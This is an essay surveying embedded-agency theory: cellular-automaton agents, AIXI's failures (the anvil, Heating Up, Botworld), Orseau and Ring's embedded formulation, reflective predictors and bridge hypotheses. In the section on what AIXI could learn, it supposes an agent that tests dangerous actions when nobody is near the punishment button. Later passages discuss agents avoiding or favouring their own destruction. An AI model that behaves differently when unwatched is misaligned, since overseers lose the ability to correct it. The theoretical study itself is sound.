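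Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that such an automaton relates to the rest of the grid as an agent does to its environment if, for some number of steps k, the k-step boundary of the internal cells is exactly the input cells. This condition means that during one update, nothing outside can affect the agent's interior unless it starts in the input cells. When the condition holds, the rest of the grid is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a world that the agent sees only in part and whose next state depends on its present state and the agent's action.

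This definition requires far more input than a typical sensor provides. Suppose the robot's works fill a block of 100 × 100 cells in Life and one update takes 1,000 steps. The boundary is then a frame 1,000 cells thick, with 2,100² − 100² = 4,400,000 cells, 440 times as many as the robot has inside. A single light sensor on one side would cover only a small part of that frame, but everything within 1,000 cells has to count as input, including whatever is behind the robot. If a stray pattern hits the robot and wrecks it, the collision is formally an observation, and the debris is the robot's new internal state. The definition has no third category for events like the stray spark in the voltage circuit, which was neither part of the circuit nor one of its inputs.

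The number of internal cells also limits what the agent can do. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent of any size has finite capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. For example, an agent with ten two-valued internal cells and an unchanging input must start repeating itself within 1,024 updates, so it can't output a 1 only at ticks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. Since the grid is endless, the world has more capacity than any agent in it.

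The definition doesn't identify the agent. Every finite patch of the grid has a boundary and a rule for its next state, so we could present even a patch of dead cells as an automaton in much the same way. A measure that Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity doesn't reliably pick out agents either. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the automaton's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past ones. A dead patch surrounded by other dead cells scores about zero, because its future is simple to begin with. But a music box with an irregular tune of 1,000 bits, which few people would call an agent, scores about 1,000 once it has played the tune through. Its next performance takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and hardly any to describe given the last one. Interactivity is also uncomputable in general,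 and Lewandowski and colleagues propose it as a goal for learning systems rather than as a way of locating them.

### Agents that move, grow or have copies

The sets X, Y and Θ are fixed in advance, so they can't track a pattern that moves, even a very simple one. A glider in Life is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If Θ is the 3 × 3 block where the glider starts, the glider has left it completely after 12 steps, and the formal automaton is now a patch of dead cells.

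We could choose a Θ large enough to cover everywhere the agent will go. For the parity robot, that would be the whole corridor, but the lamps would then be part of its internal state. A better fix is to let the set of cells depend on the state of the world, as the decoding for the chalk robot did when it looked for the bit on whichever patch was under the robot. Uniform locality helps because a pattern that works in one place works identically anywhere else with the same surroundings. But somebody has to supply the rule for which cells to follow, so we again have to judge whether a decoding does too much of the computation itself.

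The bound on capacity is correct for any fixed set of cells, but an agent that can add neighboring blank cells to itself has no fixed set. In an endless grid with nothing in the way, it could keep adding memory indefinitely, so its table could be that of a true Turing machine. Wells's external tape would then be part of the agent's body. Soares had already noted that success at prediction is much harder to define when the boundary between agent and environment can shift over time.

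Copying raises a different problem. The definition allows two automata with the same functions in two parts of the grid, but then there are two answers to where *the* agent's output goes. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* points out that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which leaves the agent without well-defined input and output channels. Suppose two parity robots stand in identical corridors with their bits equal. If their shared program answers "turn" on this tick, the wheels of both robots move. Someone asking about one patch of cells can ignore the second robot, but anyone asking what follows from the program's answer has to include both.

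### Reading beliefs from internal states

Even when we have found the right cells, the functions u and π specify only how their values change, but an agent's thinking is usually supposed to be about something. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) examines when we can consistently treat a system's physical states as beliefs.

They start with a machine that has states and inputs, and leave out its actions. An interpretation adds two things. The first is a model of some hidden part of the world, which gives the probability of each input. The second is an interpretation map, which assigns to each physical state a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires. In the simplest case, where the machine is deterministic and the hidden fact h never changes, an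 input s that takes the machine from state θ to state θ′ must satisfy

B_θ′(h) = B_θ(h) · P(s | h) / Σ_g B_θ(g) · P(s | g)

where B_θ is the belief assigned to state θ and the sum runs over all the possibilities g.

One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. It adds one for each input of the first kind and subtracts one for each input of the second. We can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose the first coin lands heads two times in three, the second lands heads one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, and each tail halves them. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, with 1 for heads, the stored difference is 2, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the machine's state represents 80% confidence in the first coin.

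Another of their machines stores both counts, here 3 and 1. We can give it the same interpretation, or we can interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin that might have any bias. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the same physical state now stands for an estimate of 2/3. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's internal dynamics alone can't settle which interpretation to choose, but they leave open that a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might. A consistent interpretation can also be false, because the definition doesn't refer to the actual environment. For example, the machine can be consistently interpreted as estimating a coin's bias even if its inputs come from a clockwork lamp.

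The parity robot has a simple interpretation of this kind, in which its bit stands for certainty about whether the number of lit ticks so far is even or odd. Even a small chance of error rules this interpretation out. Suppose the bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up wrong at each tick. Bayes's rule gives only one new belief for each old belief and input, but the bit could now land on either value. Both values would have to stand for the same belief, and that belief would favor neither even nor odd. Virgo and colleagues show that, for finite machines in general, only trivial interpretations are consistent unless some transitions have exactly zero probability. The sizes of the nonzero probabilities make no difference. Every physical device has some chance of error, so exact Bayesian consistency seems too strict a test for real agents. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist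 for approximate inference, but they don't supply them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, include actions and the real environment, and replace probabilities with sets of possibilities. An observer chooses a good set, which contains the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a non-empty set of good states that the system never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives sensory input.

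For example, the parity robot could be on a circular track with two patches, A under a lamp and B in the dark. At each tick, the wheel acts on the current bit, the sensor reads the lamp, and the bit changes.

| Bit and patch before | Wheel | Sensor | Bit and patch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, A | still | 1 | 1, A |
| 1, A | turns | 0 | 1, B |
| 1, B | turns | 1 | 0, A |
| 0, B | still | 0 | 0, B |

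The first three states form a cycle, and in the fourth the robot stays parked in the dark forever. If the observer's standard is that the robot should never be parked in the dark, the three states in the cycle are a regulating set. We can let each bit stand for the patches that occur with it in that set, so bit 0 means "I am at A" and bit 1 means "I am at A or B". When the robot has bit 1, turns its wheel and senses light, it can only have arrived at A, and its bit changes to 0. At other ticks the new belief is less specific than the evidence allows, but it never excludes the patch where the robot is.

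An observer who wants the robot to rest in the dark would choose the fourth state as the regulating set, and bit 0 would mean "I am at B". An observer who accepts any state would choose all four, so bit 0 and bit 1 would both mean "A or B" and the model would be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use trivial models to account for simple machines that control things well without any apparent model of them. They say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The dynamics still rule out some interpretations. No regulating set makes bit 1 mean "I am definitely at A", because a robot at A with bit 1 always moves to B and keeps the same bit.

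All these beliefs are about the track. In this framework, the environment can include the robot's position but not its circuit, so none of the circuit's states can stand for a belief about the circuit itself.

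## What goes wrong when an agent treats its machine as outside the world?

An agent on a circular track can do well without any beliefs about its own circuit, because nothing on the track interferes with the circuit. Most physical agents are less protected, since their surroundings can heat, damage, inspect or rewrite the machine that runs their thinking. Researchers have mostly studied the errors that come from treating the machine as outside the world in Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, whose definition is short enough that we can see exactly where it does this.

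### The universal prior and AIXI

AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's solution to his own prediction game. As Soares sets it out, we first choose a universal machine U and write ⟨M⟩ for the number of bits it takes to specify a machine M to U. The universal prior gives M the weight

2^(−⟨M⟩)

so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every Turing machine that prints bits, drops each one whose output disagrees with an observation, and bases its next prediction on the weights of the rest. Suppose that after the lamp readings 1, 0, 1, 1 only three machines were left, a 10-bit machine that prints 0 next and two 12-bit machines that print 1. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 2/3. In reality, infinitely many machines would be left. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever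 those probabilities are computable.

AIXI gives the same kind of weight to environment programs q, which take in the agent's actions y and return percepts x, each containing a reward r. In cycle k, it picks the action that begins the best plan up to some final cycle m:

y_k = argmax_{y_k} Σ_{x_k} … max_{y_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(x_1 … x_m | y_1 … y_m)

The sums cover the percepts that might arrive, and the maxima assume that AIXI will choose the best action each time. The factor ξ is the total weight of the programs that answer those actions with exactly those percepts:

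ξ(x_1 … x_m | y_1 … y_m) = Σ 2^(−length of q), over every q with q(y_1 … y_m) = x_1 … x_m

These programs can describe any computable world, including a laboratory with a computer in it. The dualism comes from how the formula treats actions. It feeds the y's to q from outside, and its later maximums rest on the assumption that AIXI will still be there, with its memory intact, doing the same calculation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, identify this assumption as the source of the dualism. AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but its policy (the rule that turns a history into an action) is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

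No computer can run AIXI. Arguments about a physical AIXI usually concern AIXItl, a computable version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

### A world too big to consider

Soares points out that limits of this kind rule out the predictor's own world. Suppose a predictor considers every program shorter than 20 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps between observations. There are about a million such programs, so the predictor needs about a billion steps per turn. A world that contains the predictor needs at least that many, which is far over the limit of 1,000, so the predictor gives its own world probability zero. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the predictor would then need about 10^15 steps.

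Solomonoff's original predictor avoids this problem only because it is larger than any world it considers. AIXI has a related problem because it considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable.

A predictor with this fault can still do well in the corridor, where a very short program gives the pattern of the lamps. The fault matters when the agent's observations depend on a calculation as large as its own. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, describes two identical AIXItl agents meeting. Neither has a hypothesis large enough to contain the other, so they could never fully understand each other. Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about worlds it can't compute, and in 2015 he knew of no satisfactory theory of how to do that.

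### A prize for staying cool

Soares's Heating Up game shows a failure that does not depend on the size of the world. An agent faces a box of ten prizes that is meant to give each agent one. Action P takes one prize. Action X breaks the box open and takes all ten, but to work out how to do X, the agent must reverse a hash, a function that takes little computation to evaluate and an enormous amount to reverse. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

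| Action | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 |

An environment program in AIXI's formula receives only the action. If one agent outputs P at once and another outputs P after an hour of heavy calculation, the program gets the same input from both and must return the same reward. But the real box gives a prize only to the first agent. The parity robot's running-bit and recounting programs could also get different rewards, because they give off different amounts of heat.

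We could count heat as another output of the agent. But AIXI's formula treats every output as a free choice, and an agent's hardware determines whether it can output X while staying cool. Soares adds that the game makes it unclear what an agent's alternatives are. If a deterministic world computes a deterministic agent and the agent outputs P, we need some account of what "would have happened" had it output X.

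### An anvil and the end of input

Suppose AIXItl controls a robot that has never suffered serious damage, and the robot is holding an anvil over its own computer. Bensinger argues that AIXItl wouldn't understand the danger. It could predict that the casing will break, but it can't conclude that the anvil will destroy its memories, because its formula treats its future actions as the result of its present memories plus whatever it perceives next. If dirt has sometimes blurred the camera's lens, AIXItl might even expect to see better with the camera gone.

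AIXI has some way to represent the end of its input, since some environment programs halt or loop forever without printing anything more. Wyeth and Hutter also note that the distributions in this theory allow an interaction to stop. Bensinger's better argument is that AIXI gives less weight to a program that describes the laboratory and adds a rule for stopping when the anvil lands, because it is longer than the same program without the rule. If the rule takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their weights.

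AIXI may not need a concept of death to avoid the anvil, since expecting zero reward forever would be enough. A program that simulates the laboratory's physics and reports the signal on the robot's input wire might print only 0s after the wire breaks, without any special rule. Bensinger doubts that the simplest program to fit a long and varied history would predict this. Nobody has proved whether it would, and the answer may depend on the choice of U.

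### Winning by becoming another program

In Botworld, a simulated grid world, robots carry items and run programs that other robots can inspect. One game has two squares and three time steps. The player's robot starts in the left square, its home. A second robot stands in the right square with a valuable item, and the player wins if the item is in the home square at the end. The second robot moves left only if a visitor has been in its square for two turns and the visitor's program is exactly the smallest Turing machine that never acts. To win, the player has to move right and replace its own program with that machine.

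Suppose the player searches for the program that would earn the most and then outputs whatever that program would output. It finds the winning program, which moves right, rewrites itself and does nothing more. The player moves right and then does nothing. But it has only simulated the rewriting, so its own code is still the search program. The second robot inspects this code, finds the wrong program and stays where it is.

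Critics of this example replied that AIXI itself searches over actions rather than programs, and that if "rewrite me" is a command the robot's body obeys, the simulated plan will output the command and the rewriting will actually happen. Both points seem right, so the example's account of a simulated rewrite applies only to some designs. But if rewriting isn't among the outputs, AIXI's search leaves out the winning plan. In either case, the reward depends on which program the agent is running, and AIXI's formula has no variable for that.

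### What AIXI could learn from experience

Bensinger wrote his essay as a dialogue, in which a capable defender of AIXI mainly replies that it can learn such facts because its hypotheses include every computable world. She suggests attaching a scanner that reads AIXItl's transistors and reports them on its input tape. Its trainers could then make many barely safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down. A reader reported in a comment that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. By this second-hand account, Hutter thinks an agent with a camera will watch its own body at work and form a model of it, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

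This reply is convincing for damage that the agent survives. Another reader imagines an AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. When one machine breaks, the agent receives nothing from that place and its actions there have no effect. It can learn that losing machines reduces its reward, and it may generalise this to losing all of them.

Total destruction is harder to learn to avoid, because no agent can learn from its own destruction. The defender proposes that a human punish AIXI as it approaches anything dangerous. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI what its trainers consider deadly. AIXI may also notice that it is punished only when someone is near the punishment button, and test the cliff edge when nobody is there.

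People mostly learn about death from what happens to others. Bensinger says that AIXI can't do this, because it doesn't take itself to be one of the agents it observes. One of his readers describes an experiment that might solve this problem. Several AIXItl agents share a room, and each can plug into the others' streams of observations and rewards. Someone drops an anvil on one of them, and the rest find that its stream has turned to garbage. If one short rule covers all the streams, including the agent's own, an exception for its own stream takes extra bits to specify, so a preference for simpler hypotheses would count against the agent being immortal. This may well be enough to keep an AIXItl away from anvils, but the agent has to link its own stream to one of the machines in the room, and the theory of how it should do this is unfinished.

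Experience helps much less in the other three cases. A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the agent sees, so the bounded predictor can find a smaller program that predicts well but can never find the true one. In the Heating Up game, AIXItl does roughly the same large amount of calculation every turn. After enough rounds it would correctly predict a reward of 0 for both P and X, but it still wouldn't stop thinking sooner, because how long it thinks isn't one of the actions it chooses between. In Botworld it could learn that moving right and waiting earns nothing and still never try rewriting itself, because that option is missing too.

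### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary altogether. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, while an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Even this step rules out a universally best agent, because for any agent, some environment detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

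They then drop the outside device, so that the environment also computes the agent. π_t stands for the bits that make up the agent at time t, both program and memory. The value of a history of such states is

V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 of at most l bits that has the highest value V(π_1). The equation contains no actions or percepts, and nobody maximises anything after the start. Orseau and Ring say that only the writer of π_1 makes a genuine choice, and they accept that the programmers are part of the environment too.

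The Heating Up game fits this equation. Let u be the fraction of the ten prizes that the agent ends up with, and give all the weight to the end of the game. A program that immediately takes one prize has a value of 0.1. Suppose a program that tries to reverse the hash succeeds without overheating 5% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Its value is 0.05, so the quick program is better. If a stronger fan raises the chance of success to 20%, the hash-reversing program has a value of 0.2 and becomes the better choice. ρ also describes how the anvil and the code inspector in Botworld affect the agent's bits.

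Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment uses that tape like any other. They also describe an agent in Conway's Game of Life whose initial program is a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so a good initial square avoids or withstands incoming gliders. This agent can drift away from its original cells, unlike the automata that Lewandowski and colleagues define, whose cells are fixed.

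Soares objects that the definition requires us to supply ρ, a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment. He wanted to know how an agent inside the world should arrive at such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", and suggest starting from a universal distribution and biasing it with everything we know. Wyeth and Hutter think that the definition captures all the problems of embedding but makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares's objection seems correct, but the equation is still valuable as a standard, because it can be used to evaluate an agent that overheats correctly if whoever supplies ρ has already worked out the physics.

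The definition also doesn't specify how an agent should reason about itself. An agent that calculates the effects of its actions changes the world by calculating. Orseau and Ring deal with this by ranking whole programs by their results, whether or not the best program reasons about itself, but the ranking gives little help to anyone who has to write such a program. *New paper* (2014), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one difficulty that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found. In their model, which is based on formal logic, a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Some naive ways of doing this lead the agent to reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

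### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter change AIXI much less. AIXI's prior covers programs that produce percepts when given actions. Their joint AIXI applies the universal distribution to the alternating sequence of actions and percepts, y_1, x_1, y_2, x_2, ..., as if one process produced both. It still chooses its actions by planning, but its prior now includes hypotheses about where those actions come from.

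As a result, the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. Suppose the parity robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, the lamps are on and the robot turns its wheel 90% of the time. In the second, the lamps are off and it turns its wheel 30% of the time. If the robot turns its wheel, the odds become 3 to 1 for the first hypothesis, so the chance of light is 75%. If it stays still, the chance of light is 12.5%. A robot rewarded for light would therefore turn its wheel, although the wheel has no effect on the lamps. Philosophers call choosing the action that would be the best news about the world evidential decision theory.

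Wyeth and Hutter prove both a negative and a positive result about joint AIXI's predictions. The negative result uses a very simple environment, in which the reward always copies the last action. For some endless sequence of actions, the probability that the joint distribution assigns to the full record of rewards shrinks to zero, so joint AIXI never fully learns to expect the copy. AIXI's own distribution keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, whatever the actions.

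The universal distribution leaves some probability that the sequence ends, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The positive result depends on rescaling them to add up to 1. The agent then learns any deterministic computable environment, and the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions, including the troublesome one. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

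The negative result depends on an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They had to assume the worst about its actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers. So although its hypotheses treat actions as products of the world, none of them includes the process that actually produces those actions.

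### Agents that predict their own actions

Some earlier designs gave an agent beliefs about itself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard proposed agents that model themselves, partly so they could judge whether more computing resources would be worth having. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about which policy it is running and predicts its own behaviour. But it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so learning about one gives it no information about the other.

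Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. It uses these beliefs to predict what it will do and what it will then perceive. When it plans, it replaces the predictions of its own actions with the policy it is trying to improve, but keeps the predictions of percepts given actions.

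These results depend on a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent to give the actual universe positive probability from the start. If it does, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's predictions and perhaps its best policy, and the new best policy may not be on the first agent's list. Adding that one can change the first agent's best policy again, and so on.

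Meulemans and colleagues define a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use that same predictor, and prove that one exists. An older approach to the same problem uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the device. With either tool, an agent can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition while considering every computable universe.

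Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, under the universal prior, an agent's policy carries information about its surroundings. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated agents, so it has a higher prior probability. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself therefore expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. In general, agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Someone who rejects evidential decision theory will see this cooperation as a mistake, for the same reason that the robot shouldn't turn its wheel to get light.

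This work solves much of Soares's first problem, since the agent no longer assigns probability zero to the universe that contains it. But it relies on ideal predictors that no physical computer could run exactly. It also models only the agent's behaviour as part of the world, because a universe is a distribution over actions and percepts, which simulates the agent without specifying what implements it. The heat of a calculation or the contents of a program can appear in the model only through their effects on later percepts. The agent also still can't choose to think for less time.

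### The interpreter outside the program

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett objects to all the designs that specify an agent as a program. He points out that what a program does depends on its interpreter, meaning the hardware or other software that runs it. He uses the term "computational dualism" for ignoring this dependence, because doing so treats software as a mind and hardware as its body. In his view, claims about a program's intelligence aren't objective unless they take the interpreter into account.

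The parity robot's program describes different robots under different interpreters. If we list the new bit for each row of the robot's table, the program is the string 0110. An interpreter that reads each 1 in the string as 0, and each 0 as 1, will run it as a robot that flips its bit in darkness and keeps it in light.

The same problem affects AIXI's beliefs, because the universal prior depends on the length of programs for a particular machine U. Even a three-bit change in length can matter, although the problem is often treated as minor because switching to another universal machine changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 in every cycle when its wheel stays still and would get 1 if it turned. Let H be the false hypothesis that staying still gives 0.6 but turning the wheel even once gives zero reward forever after. We can build a universal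 machine that runs H when its program is 0, 10 or 110. When a program begins with 111, the machine runs the rest as U would, so every program for U still works and is only three bits longer. But H now has a weight of at least 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

Under this prior, turning the wheel has an expected reward of at most 0.125 per cycle, even if every other hypothesis predicts the maximum reward. Staying still has an expected reward of at least 7/8 × 0.6 = 0.525. So AIXI never turns the wheel, and as long as it stays still, H predicts every reward correctly and loses no weight. Jan Leike and Hutter proved a general result of this kind in 2015. The reply that AIXI would learn from experience doesn't always hold, because here AIXI's own choices keep it from ever getting the evidence it needs.

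Orseau and Ring's definition is the least vulnerable to Bennett's objection, because the environment runs the agent and so the interpreter is part of ρ. But if we follow their advice and start from a universal distribution for ρ, we have to choose a universal machine U to define it.

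## How could an agent link its sensory data to a place in the world?

An agent could know every law of physics and the exact state of the world and still be unable to predict its next sensor reading. Suppose two parity robots are in the corridor, one under a lit lamp and one in the dark. A complete model of the corridor gives a reading of 1 for one sensor and 0 for the other, but it doesn't identify which sensor is the agent's. *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024) describes the standard method for predicting what will happen to an agent next, which is to use physics to predict how the world develops and then locate the agent in it, but physics has no rule for the second step.

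An agent could use a bridge hypothesis, which links its sensory data to particular physical states in its world-model. The agent assigns this hypothesis a probability, which it can revise in light of evidence. To update by Bayes's rule, an agent needs the probability of its data under each hypothesis, and a hypothesis that describes only atoms doesn't assign a probability to seeing a patch of yellow unless a bridge hypothesis connects the two. Rob Bensinger made bridge hypotheses central to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it and runs its computations.

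### Cai and the coloured tiles

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger imagines a program called Cai whose only data are the colours cyan, magenta and yellow. So far it has received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai assumes that it is the middle tile of a closed 3 × 3 grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that tiles affect each other only across shared edges. Under these assumptions, each group of four colours comes from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order, and Cai can't see the corner tiles.

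Hypothesis A has a simple bridge: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Its physics takes four rules.

1. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades.
2. As an exception, a white tile between a white tile and a grey one turns black.
3. A black tile between two white ones turns white.
4. As an exception, it stays black if it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only rule 1. Its bridge is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

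We can run both from the same starting grid. The bottom row and Cai's own tile are black, the east tile is grey and the rest are white. "Exchange" means that a white tile beside a grey one turns grey and a grey tile beside a white one turns white. The table leaves out the black tiles that never change.

| Tick | Colours | Tiles in A that aren't white | Tiles in B that aren't white |
|---|---|---|---|
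| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | CYYY | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | CYCM | north black, east grey | north grey, east grey |
| 4 | CYYY | north-east grey | north-west grey, north-east grey |
| 5 | not yet seen | north black, east grey | west grey, north grey, east grey |

Hypotheses A and B diverge at tick 3, when Cai sees cyan to the north. In A, the tile has turned black by rule 2, while in B it has turned grey and only looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but in B the grey has also spread to a corner that Cai can't see. A therefore predicts CYCM at tick 5 and B predicts CMCM, so the colour to the west will distinguish them.

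### Why the shortest total may be the wrong choice

Before tick 5, Cai could add the length of the physics to the length of the bridge and prefer the hypothesis with the smaller total. If we count each pairing, rule and exception as one item, A has seven items and B has five, so Cai would prefer B. But nothing in B's world explains why grey should look different to the north. A sensor that confuses two shades in one direction would be a faulty physical object, and in both hypotheses Cai is a plain black tile with no room for such a sensor.

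Bensinger warns against penalizing complicated bridges too lightly or too heavily. An agent that penalizes them too lightly could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. An agent that penalizes them too heavily would conclude that the world is a set of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because that makes the bridge trivial. His follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, adds that we might give bridge hypotheses the wrong penalty relative to hypotheses about the world.

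In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) wants the agent to favour hypotheses on which it has physical parts that correspond "in plausible ways" to its computational states. For example, Cai might have a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and learn that its perceptions depend on the left side and its decisions act through the right. Under this constraint, B's exception would need a matching oddity somewhere in Cai's body. A total length can't express this constraint, but Bensinger doesn't give a formula for the penalties or an explicit argument against adding the lengths. The constraint also depends mostly on what counts as "plausible", and he says that even formalising how bridge hypotheses should work in principle is an open problem.

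### Does a universal predictor find its own bridge?

Several readers thought there was no such problem to solve. One of them, commenting on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, supposes that a computable function S gives the state of the world at each time t. A universal predictor considers every program, including those that compute S(t) and then apply some function f, which finds the machine that is running the predictor and returns its input bits. Such a program predicts

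f(S(t))

as the data at time t. The function f is the bridge, and nobody had to specify it. Programs with a bad f make wrong predictions and drop out like any others, so the reader calls the bridge "naturally emergent".

This view also removes the worry about two separate penalties, because each program has a single length. Another reader points out that Cai could write A and B as Python programs with no separate bridging part, and they would predict the same colours. The division between physics and bridge would then be only a convenient way to organise a program. For example, if a lens turns Cai's image upside down, one program can represent the lens as an object in the world and another can represent it as a quirk of Cai's vision, yet both make the same predictions.

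In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger replies that an agent needs one process to supply data and another to hold the expectations that the data revise. If the two weren't connected, the agent would collect colour data and then discard it. That is right, but a universal predictor has such a connection, since it compares the bits a program prints with the bits that arrive. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose notes were the basis for Bensinger's essay, accepted nearly all of the first reader's account. The remaining dispute is whether an agent can safely act on the f that emerges.

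### The odds in bits

The universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so the readers' argument can be put in numbers. Suppose the shortest program for the world takes 500 bits and the rule for reading off the agent's data takes another 100. If we can join them at no extra cost, the whole takes 600 bits. A rival program of 650 bits prints the same data directly, without modelling a world at all. The odds in favour of the world with its reading rule are

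2^(−600) / 2^(−650) = 2^50

or about 1.1 × 10^15 to 1. The split between world and rule doesn't affect this ratio: 450 bits of physics with a 150-bit bridge would get the same weight.

These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. As a rough guide, 100 bits can pick out one of about 1.3 × 10^30 places, if the rule only has to give an address. When the data are rich, a description that goes through the world tends to be shorter, because a few laws can account for patterns that the direct program would have to describe one by one.

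Poor data reverse this advantage. A parity robot parked under a lamp reads 1 at every tick, and a program of perhaps 30 bits prints that sequence. Total simplicity favors this program over the 600-bit one by 2^570 to 1. The shorter program predicts perfectly as long as nothing changes, but it doesn't represent the lamp, the corridor or the robot. An agent that relied on it would have no reason to protect its sensor, so this seems to be the clearest case in which choosing a program by total simplicity gives a bad result.

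Rule length does help with Putnam's rock. To claim that the agent's data come from a rock, someone has to label the rock's states to fit the data. If the readings look random, this takes about one bit per reading, so after 1,000 readings the rule is about 1,000 bits long, while the rule that reads the sensor's wire is the same length as before. The labels also don't help predict the next reading. One reader used this to propose a test for implementation, in which a physical object embodies an agent's computation if the agent, by learning from its data in the ordinary way, would eventually settle on the bridge to that object. The test rules out the rock but perhaps not the logbook, because "count the 1s in the record" is a very short rule.

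### When the hardware changes

Suppose an engineer moves the parity robot's sensor from one wire to another. A rule that reads the old wire takes 100 bits. A rule that also includes the date of the change and the position of the new wire takes 140. A more general rule, "read whichever wire feeds the bit", takes 115. These lengths are again only illustrative.

Before the change, the three rules agree on every reading, and the old-wire rule outweighs the general one by 2^15 to 1, or 32,768 to 1. So the predictor assigns a high probability to continuing to see whatever is on the old wire. Once the readings from the two wires differ, the old-wire rule is eliminated, and the general rule outweighs the dated one by 2^25 to 1, about 34 million to 1. The predictor has learned something true about its own body and can handle the next change of wire. But it had to make a wrong prediction first, which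 is harmless when a wire changes but not when the agent doesn't survive the change.

The reader who defended f considered an input register made of capacitors, which store charge. The shortest f might be "the electric field at these points". That function still has a value after someone smashes or removes the capacitors, so the predictor would keep forecasting data for a machine that is no longer there. Or f might become undefined, and the predictor would have to use other programs. If the agent's rewards had been unusually low, those programs might predict an average reward, leading the agent to favour its own destruction. If the register was a perfect measuring instrument, the shortest f might skip the register and describe the quantity it measured. The agent would then try to raise that quantity, whatever it expected to happen to its reward circuit.

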